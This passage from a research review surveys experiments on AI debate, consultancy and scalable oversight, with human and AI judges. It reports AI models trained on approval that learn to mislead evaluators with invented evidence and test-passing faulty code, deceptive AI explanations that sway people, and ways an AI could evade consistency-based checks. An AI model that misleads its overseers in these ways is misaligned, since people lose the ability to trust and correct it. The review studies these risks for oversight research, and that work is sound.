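Hearing a case for each answer accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. Letting the advocates rebut each other added 3.7 points on the harder questions and almost nothing on the easier ones. A judge choosing between one advocate and two should still prefer two, but comparing debate with a single consultant exaggerates how much rebuttal helps.

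The most serious limitation is that all of these experiments used the same kind of question, one whose answer was in a text the advocates could quote. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified evidence, a dishonest advocate could invent an alternative story and the judge could not tell. In their own trials without a hidden text, debate mostly failed to make AI judges more accurate. They expect useful debates in other fields to need an equivalent of verified quotations, such as experimental data in physics.

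To avoid questions that were too easy to settle with a quotation, Michael and colleagues kept only those that earlier readers had said required more than a sentence or two of context. Even so, an average debate revealed less than a twentieth of the story. They point out that some knowledge, such as patterns an expert has learned from many examples, may not reduce to a few passages.

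## Debate experiments in which the judge lacks expertise or holds a mistaken belief

A quotation from a short story proves what happened in it, because the events exist only in the text, but a quotation from a medical paper proves only that somebody wrote it. The research might be badly designed, or better research might contradict it, and a judge without medical training has to rely on the advocates to find out whether either is true. The judge may also start with a mistaken belief that the honest advocate has to overcome.

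When people hear experts disagree, they usually lack expertise or hold a mistaken belief about the subject. Debate still helped judges in experiments that reproduced these conditions, but much less than when the judge only lacked access to a text.

### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with opposing views of the pandemic. They screened 650 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants, and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles.

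Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. The judge then questioned either two copies of the AI model GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or a single copy assigned to one side at random. The advocates could cite scientific sources. After three rounds, the judge answered again. The table shows how often the judges were right.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
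|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate had a ten-point advantage over consultancy in judges' accuracy overall, with 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics. Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups, but consultancy lowered it among mainstream judges and raised it among sceptics. The larger advantage among mainstream judges therefore doesn't show that debate works better on people whose views are already sound. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.13), as could debate's advantage among sceptics (*p* = 0.2).

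The sceptics also weren't very mistaken about these particular claims, since they got 62% of them right at the start. Someone's general outlook doesn't reliably predict which specific claims they will get wrong. For example, a keen supporter of masks might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

Judges who started with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence provide a better test of mistaken belief. Debate corrected a third of their answers and consultancy corrected 42%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

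Judges were overconfident after both procedures. Treating their confidence ratings as probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The score after debate is only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by answering 50% every time.

Rahman and colleagues also tried claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. Their evidence about people therefore comes entirely from COVID-19.

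### Claims about unfamiliar technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues chose topics on which people were likely to have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including exoplanets, quantum computers and artificially printed organs. Each of the 507 participants judged one case in one of five versions of the experiment.

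1. The participant chose between two general beliefs, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. The researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong believers roughly equal.
2. The participant chose between two specific statements and gave a confidence rating. One said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other said that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea wasn't viable.
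3. In the debate versions, the participant read a finished debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words.
4. The participant chose between the specific statements again.

In the debate about supersonic flight, the honest advocate pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The dishonest advocate replied that a country cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Anyone who remembers Concorde will find this absurd, but a judge who had never heard of it had only the honest advocate's word that it flew, because no software verified the evidence.

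Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged a debate alone. In the consultancies, where 80 people questioned a single copy of Claude, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The 16-point rise probably overstates the effect of debate, because the people who judged alone happened to start well below 50%, which left them more room to improve. Two other groups also answered before and after reading a debate, and discussed it only after giving both answers. Combining all three groups gives a more reliable estimate.

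| What the judges did afterwards | People | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Discussed the debate with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Discussed the debate with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

On this larger sample, debate raised accuracy by about ten points from a starting level close to chance.

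The advantage over consultancy is less certain. The 92 people who judged alone finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but a standard two-proportion test gives *p* ≈ 0.25. With all 324 people, the gap is ten points and *p* ≈ 0.11. Also, only the consultancy judges could ask questions. Rahman and colleagues provide better evidence that debate beats a single adviser who is wrong half the time, because they let judges ask questions in both procedures and had 448 sessions of each.

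In both experiments, the judges were still far from fully accurate after the debates. If the maximum achievable accuracy was close to 100%, debate closed about a fifth of the gap between the judges' starting accuracy and that maximum in each experiment. When people debated stories hidden from the judge, debate closed about three-quarters of the gap. Many of the technology questions could be settled in a minute with a search engine, but the rules forbade using one.

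### Correcting mistakes and protecting right answers

A judge's accuracy can rise because wrong answers become right or because fewer right answers become wrong. Readers can separate the two using the published figures.

| Experiment and procedure | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 46% | 31% |
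| Technology, debate | 35% | 16% |
| Technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both experiments, consultancy corrected at least as many mistakes as debate. Debate did better overall because it led far fewer people to abandon a right answer.

In the COVID-19 results, judges were less likely to abandon their initial answer when the advocate faced an opponent, whether that answer was right or wrong. Judges who began with a wrong answer changed their minds 75% of the time after meeting a truthful consultant, but only 45% of the time in a debate, where a dishonest opponent could reply to the truthful advocate. Judges who began with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time after meeting a dishonest consultant, compared with 15% in a debate.

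Which effect matters more depends on how often a single adviser would be honest. In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when the consultant defended a falsehood. With an adviser who told the truth 70% of the time, they would have been right about 70% of the time, the same as with debate, and they would have done better with a more honest one. This assumes that judges would treat a mostly honest adviser as they treated these consultants, which they might not.

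Debate also did not lead most people with a mistaken general belief to the right answer. In the three groups that read debates about technology, their accuracy rose from 28% to 44%, which is still worse than chance. The accuracy of people with the right general belief rose from 65% to 70%. Those with the mistaken belief improved more, but they also had more mistakes to correct.

A judge who has given up a mistaken belief should also do better on related questions. Carro and colleagues therefore gave 89 other people a debate on one question and then asked them a different one from the same topic. Someone who had read about the American ban, for example, might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered the question they had just read about. The researchers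 take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. However, with so few people, the result was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested whether a jury can outvote one member's mistake. They sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, matching people who had read the same debate. The members never met. A simple majority vote gave the right answer in 45 groups (62.5%), up from 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident members raised the total to 47 groups (65.3%), the highest accuracy that people reached in the experiment.

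The extra benefit from weighting is thus two groups. Voting itself helps about as much as arithmetic predicts. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right 63% of the time.

Voting didn't help groups in which most members shared a mistaken general belief. These groups reached the right answer 42% of the time by simple majority and 44% with weighted votes, compared with 83% and 86% for the other groups. An overseer who could recruit people with sound background beliefs would gain much more from voting, but may not know which beliefs are sound on an unsettled question.

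Discussing the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. When small groups talked for three to ten minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. People who discussed the debate with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements, also grew more confident. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

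In Salerno and colleagues' mock trials, by contrast, discussion helped jurors tell a strong expert from a weak one if they had heard an explanation of a study's flaws. Those jurors had up to half an hour and could compare two research designs. The people in the chat rooms had a few hundred words of conflicting assertions, so they may have had little to teach one another.

### AI models with beliefs of their own

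Both research teams also used AI models as judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of their human participants, including age, politics and opinions about COVID-19, and told it to judge as those people would. GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time with these personas after debates in which the advocates knew the persona, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for the human participants.

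GPT-4o was both the judge and the advocate, so this is weak evidence that a less capable judge can supervise a more capable advocate. The personas also didn't make its judgments more like the participants'. After a debate, it agreed with the corresponding person 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one.

The models that judged the debates about technology were less capable overall than Claude Opus 4.5, but they had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training. When they were not assigned a belief, most of them were much more accurate than the human judges before the debate began.

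| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, were statistically significant. A judge that already knows nine answers in ten can improve only slightly after a debate but could become much less accurate, so we can't learn much from these results about AI judges that face questions they can't answer. Most of the models were still more accurate after debate than people were. Someone who wanted the right answers to these questions would have done better to ask one of those models directly than to read a debate.

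To create mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a false general belief. They told the models to answer from that point of view, but to revise it if they met strong enough reasons. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how a model balanced those instructions rather than whether the debate persuaded it.

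Groups of AI judges did best when their members differed. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus became less accurate as they deliberated, falling from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, the only copy with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only copy with the wrong answer corrected it just 18% of the time. Deliberation raised the accuracy of seven-judge groups drawn from several models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The members of these mixed groups also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

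### Rhetoric and speaking order

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. Rhetorical style unrelated to the facts shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

The researchers separately found that judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without added rhetoric, the figures were 75% and 32%. If speaking first has an effect this large, it could outweigh the entire gain from debate in the experiments on COVID-19 and technology.

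But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the gap may come partly or entirely from differences in how hard the stories were. Showing each debate in both orders would separate the two explanations. Carro and colleagues did this with their debates about technology.

Across all the detective debates, judges were right only about 52% of the time. As in the experiments where debate worked well, the advocates had a text that the judges had not seen. But here the judges could not ask questions, and no software marked genuine quotations. The researchers had also picked the innocent character whom earlier readers suspected most as the false suspect.

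Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy either. Those who gave one of the two highest ratings on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time. In the debates about technology, by contrast, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. An overseer who plans to accept only confident verdicts would need to check that confidence predicts accuracy for the type of question being judged.

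### Non-programmers judging debates about code

The people who judged claims about masks or Concorde mostly lacked facts. Researchers at New York University tried to create a gap in skill instead by asking people who couldn't program to judge debates about computer code.

Each judge saw a short program, its input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. AI models argued for the outputs, either in a debate or as a single consultant. The judges could also use a search engine. Five people who had all worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues took part in each of two pilots, which consisted of ten debates and ten consultancies.

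In the first pilot, GPT-4 Turbo could not make a plausible case for wrong answers to easy questions. One program counted the sentences that began with "I", and the input was "Hello world", so the answer was zero. The consultant defending the answer "one" claimed that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. The judge kept asking for a concrete reason, didn't get one, and saw through the claim. Another judge worked through a program step by step without needing the advocates.

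The second pilot used harder programs and a different model, Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help when its instructions hinted at deception. The researchers removed those hints and gave the dishonest side a doctored record of the program's steps. The model still made obvious mistakes on both sides. For example, one consultant stated that 14 was less than 5.

The researchers then dropped the project in that form, though they didn't regard it as a failure of debate. Judges had done well even with a single consultant, so the models weren't managing to exploit the judges' ignorance. An experiment can't show whether a procedure helps judges resist deception if none of the models deceives competently.

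These were models from early 2024. Newer ones program far better, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued for false statements throughout the debates about technology, so a similar experiment might now create the gap.

### Chess players with lying advisers

Chess offers a simpler way to create a gap in skill, because ratings measure players' strength and the result of the game shows whether the advice worked. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed building AI advisers far stronger than the players they advised, with some of the advisers trying to make the player lose. Volunteers later tried the idea with human advisers and called it *deception chess*. In both of their games, a weak player was advised by three stronger players while playing against a computer, and two of the advisers were secretly trying to make the player lose.

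The player in the first game was rated roughly 800 to 900 and the advisers about 1,500 to 1,600, a gap at which the stronger side would win nearly every game. The player won, but afterwards gave a 70% probability that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

The player won without working out which adviser to trust. The liars recommended mostly good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust, and those moves helped the player. At one point the honest adviser suggested a poor queen move. One of the liars called it a plot and persuaded the player to choose a different move, which was the best one available. Later everybody distrusted the honest adviser's suggestion of a winning pawn advance because it looked like a needless sacrifice, which illustrates that an honest expert is at a disadvantage when the right answer looks wrong to a novice.

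In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were rated about 1,900. The player sometimes misread the notation and was short of time. At the decisive moment, one of the two liars suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the player captured the rook, lost the queen on the next move and was soon checkmated. The player said afterwards that they had been sure the honest adviser was lying and hadn't realised that there were two liars.

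The organiser never arranged a third game, and two games without a comparison group can't show how often lying advisers succeed. The organiser did notice that the advisers argued differently with the newcomer. They could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead, so they relied on general principles, which the liars could cite as easily as the honest adviser.

This is a problem for the formal debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, in which a long dispute narrows to one point that the judge can check. In chess, that point might be a position five moves ahead where one side has lost a piece. A newcomer who can't follow the five moves can't check it. But spotting the fatal mistake in the second game required looking only one move ahead, and with more time, the honest adviser might have been able to point to the piece that was about to take the queen.

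## Experiments with a single AI adviser

Most people who check an AI system's work have one answer from a system that is usually right, and no second system arguing the other side. Unlike in consultancy, a judge who always agrees with such a system will score well despite catching none of its mistakes.

To be more accurate than the adviser, a judge must reject more wrong answers than right ones. An adviser who is right 75% of the time gives three right answers for every wrong one, so the judge must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge must be more than nine times as likely. The evidence warrants a good deal of trust in such an adviser, so trusting them isn't truth bias.

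### An early success

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable chat assistant. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Some were exam questions from MMLU, and others were about stories from QuALITY, the collection used in the debate experiments. Participants could search the story but had only five minutes, too little time to read it.

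| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People using the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people using the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People who used the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant's best score on its own. They described sensible ways of questioning it. Some asked for individual facts before asking the whole question, or asked whether each option was true, restarting the conversation between options. On the story questions, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

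The results came from only four people for each type of question. Bowman and colleagues had hired five, but they left out the best scorer in each group, who had scored 84% or 89% without help, because the experiment needed judges who knew less than the assistant. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do for a real overseer. Participants sometimes believed confident false claims. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on story questions.

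### Beating the adviser without catching its mistakes

In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts of these conversations. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they didn't consult the assistant. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger assistant.

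This doesn't show that talking to the assistant did harm, because people probably ask more about questions they find difficult. But it fits a simple rule in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the assistant's. To see how much this rule can achieve, suppose a person knows the answers to 43 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 57, and the assistant does about equally well on both groups.

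| | Right on the 43 the person knows | Right on the other 57 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 43 | 14 | 57 |
| Assistant alone | 25 | 32 | 57 |
| Person following the rule | 43 | 32 | 75 |

The person and the assistant each score 57 alone, as they did in the experiment. The rule raises the score to 75, almost exactly what the real participants achieved. Yet this person never catches a mistake, because they accept all 25 of the assistant's wrong answers to the questions they don't know and never look at its answers to the others.

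The close match is partly luck. An easy question is probably easy for both the person and the assistant, and the more their knowledge overlaps, the less the rule helps. Careful questioning may therefore have contributed some of the real gain. The rule also becomes less useful as assistants improve, and if an assistant knows everything the person knows, following the rule gives the assistant's own score.

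The rule can't explain the gain on the story questions, because nobody knew the stories beforehand. Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy on these questions. Participants could check the assistant's claims against the text, much as judges in the debate experiments relied on verified quotations.

### Questions outside the judge's knowledge

Recchia's team then tested people on subjects they would know little about, namely contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, talked to the AI model GPT-3.5, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of each person's four questions. They also taught everyone the questioning strategies that had seemed to help Bowman's participants.

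People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Those who only talked to it then scored 69%, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting its answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

Every participant faced one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of 192 (38%) answered it correctly. The published totals imply that participants rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they needed to be more than three times as likely.

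Even 72 is too high a count of the people who caught a mistake. In 20 of those conversations, the model switched to supporting the right answer. Another 12 people either got no useful information, seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, already knew the answer, or looked it up. In the remaining 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, the person drew out a contradiction or worked out the right answer from the model's replies.

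The extended version of *Confirmation bias* found, in an unplanned comparison, that reading arguments for both options did help people when the model was wrong. But the arguments also made people trust the model less in general. Since the model was usually right, those people had worse Brier scores (0.376, versus 0.329 for the others).

### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Participants in that experiment spent only about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. For a second experiment, Recchia's team recruited 106 freelancers who each answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks.

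1. The participant gave a probability for each of the two options.
2. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12.
3. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.
4. Everyone gave new probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and then gave a final answer.

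People who did not have the research questions were right 74% of the time, and those who had them were right 73%. After roughly 16 hours of research each, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

People became more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, but the increase was smaller when it was wrong. Among those without the research questions, the odds they gave its answer rose by about twice the factor when it was right. For example, a move from 50% to 67% confidence in a wrong answer would correspond to a move from 50% to about 80% in a right one. The research questions made no difference when GPT-4 was wrong, and made people slightly less trusting when it was right.

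People were on average more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them online than before, even though the research should have exposed some of the mistakes. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct.

A judge who looks for a contradiction and finds none should become only slightly more confident if the search would probably have missed one. Suppose a judge thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that research would expose a wrong answer one time in five. If the research turns up nothing, the judge's confidence should rise only to 79%. Over many wrong answers, the judge's average confidence should fall, because research will sometimes expose the error and reduce confidence from 75% to zero. The average rise that Recchia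 and colleagues observed therefore suggests that people read too much into weak support, unless they had trusted the AI too little to begin with.

The topics were also hard to research. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a nonexpert towards the truth. Another ten people did the same task using web searches but no AI, and they also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answers held anyone back, but the answers did not noticeably help either.

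### Help with checking facts

Researchers at Google DeepMind achieved higher accuracy than their AI adviser alone by asking people only about the cases in which it was unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, while people working alone were right 75.1%.

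The researchers measured the AI fact-checker's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and calculating how often it reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where it did so 62% of the time or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Using people's votes for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

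Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of the fact-checker's report to show people. Sophie Bridgers explained in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, why higher overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose help raises people's accuracy from 70% to 90% on 80 sentences that the AI gets right, but lowers it from 60% to 30% on 20 that it gets wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 68% to 78%, even though people are much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

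The table therefore separates the two cases for the 280 difficult sentences. Where it gives no figure, it shows how accurate people were compared with those who had no help.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
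| Verdict alone | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Lower |
| Two full reports with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

A verdict combined with reasoning or a confidence score led people to rely on the AI too much. Only the selected quotations, shown with the search results, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Perhaps people could use the quotations to reach their own conclusion, and the quotations were sometimes useful even when the AI's conclusion was wrong. The two opposed reports, which resembled a one-round debate, may have had no effect because people ignored them.

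With the quotations, people's votes raised the combined system's overall accuracy to 91.3%. But as the pool of participants gained experience, their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. By then, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and the full report, with its verdict and confidence, made people less accurate on them.

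This method also depends on the AI's mistakes showing up as inconsistency. If a system reached the same false verdict all 50 times, whether through a fixed error or deliberate deception, people would never see the sentence.

### Training on human approval

None of the advisers described so far had learned to fool the people checking them. Michael and colleagues warned that training on human ratings could teach a model to do that. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in models that answered questions about stories or wrote computer programs. They used an automatic score in place of human approval during training. People then had three minutes to check an answer about a story, or ten minutes to check a program.

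Training the models raised people's approval of their work by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the work was barely more likely to be correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Trained models defended wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

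Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. The software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that scored the answers didn't see the stories, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't check it. In one version, they corrected these faults and used a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell.

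They did not repeat the tests with people or correct the other versions. They also agree that rewarding approval can encourage a model to mislead. The original experiment is still evidence that hurried people accept more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

### Explanations for false verdicts

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied false explanations directly. They asked 1,192 people to rate the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 to 5. An AI system then told them whether each statement was true, and they could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, and some participants also saw a reason for each verdict, written by GPT-3.

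When the AI called a false headline true without giving a reason, belief in the headline rose by 0.71 points, and adding a reason raised it by another 0.32. When it called a true headline false without giving a reason, belief fell by 1.72 points, and adding a reason lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not measurably less affected by the deception. People who thought they knew a lot about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less effective at making people believe false headlines, so people did pay some attention to the reasoning.

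Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be mostly because of where the ratings started, rather than the power of deception. Someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't raise their rating much when an honest explanation agrees, but can lower it a lot when a deceptive one disagrees.

The trivia results need more caution, because at least one of the published examples is mislabeled. The researchers counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treated an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange.

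### Persuasion and deception

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI persuader with human ones on questions with definite answers. People took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for right answers. A chat partner tried to steer them towards the right option on some questions and the wrong one on others. The partner was either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding.

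| Persuader | Followed towards the right answer | Followed towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| People | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, but its advantage was larger when it argued for the wrong one. If each persuader argued for the truth half the time, quiz takers would be right about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with a person. The more persuasive adviser would make them slightly less accurate, as happened in Khan and colleagues' consultancies.

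Quiz takers rejected Claude's wrong answers almost five times as often as its right ones. If they behaved the same way with a more honest adviser, they would do better than by always agreeing with it until it was right about 83% of the time. Above that, always agreeing would be more accurate. But they would probably trust a more reliable adviser more, and so catch fewer of its mistakes. The quiz takers also knew something about many of the topics, unlike most of Recchia's participants.

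AI systems have since become much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or AI system arguing for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and had prepared for about eight hours. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on average, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points more.

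The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The effects also faded, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

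These figures do not measure deception. There is no correct level of agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, so the researchers could not count a change as a mistake. People might change their minds because they learned something true and relevant, or because an argument appealed to their values. An AI could also be very good at changing political opinions and still fail to convince people of a false answer they can check.

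Hackenburg and colleagues did look at false statements. They checked the factual claims in many of the conversations and asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). By the formula used earlier for forecasters' explanations, someone relying on such impressions would pick the less accurate of two persuaders only about 52% of the time. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. But people gave only one overall impression after a conversation that might contain dozens of claims, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. They might have caught more if they had been checking individual claims with time to look them up.

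## Experiments with weaker AI models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive. Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies from 19 people, while Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million calls to AI models for one study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 982 debates about programming problems cost roughly $3, excluding the cost of obtaining the answers to be debated. With AI judges, researchers can also widen or narrow the knowledge gap by choosing a weaker or stronger judge, and can give the same transcript to several judges.

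Using a weak model in place of a person assumes that the two make similar mistakes, not just that they are similarly accurate. Suppose each is right 70% of the time, but the model accepts long arguments too readily and the person accepts familiar ones too readily. An advocate that learns to fool the model will write at length, and its success will be weak evidence of how the person would do.

### Nine sets of questions

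Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine collections and reduced each question to two possible answers. In three collections, the advocates could quote an article that the judge couldn't see. In five others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same material as the advocates and lacked only skill or background knowledge. The ninth combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

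Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of question. It compared much less favourably with a baseline in which the judge answered the question unaided.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, article hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
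| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the advocates) | Better | Worse |

Even when debate helped judges who couldn't see the article, they did better when they could read it themselves. Kenton and colleagues suggest that on tasks where nothing was hidden, Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from copies of itself. The other two judges resemble an overseer who is less skilled than the advocates, and debate gave them little or no help on these tasks. The researchers suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to these models, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly.

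They also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 about logic problems, the judge had made a reasoning mistake, often after the honest advocate had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. In the debates between people about short stories, judges most often went wrong because the honest advocate had failed to use important evidence. A better advocate could fix that, but may not help a judge who can't recognise a correct objection.

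### Advisers that choose their own answers

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chooses itself. As the adviser, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected Gemini's wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more of its right ones.

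This improvement may not show up in overall accuracy. If an adviser is right 84% of the time, rejecting an extra 20% of its wrong answers raises the judge's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, while rejecting an extra 4% of its right answers lowers it by 3.4. The two effects nearly cancel out, but an overseer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding mistakes would still prefer the debate.

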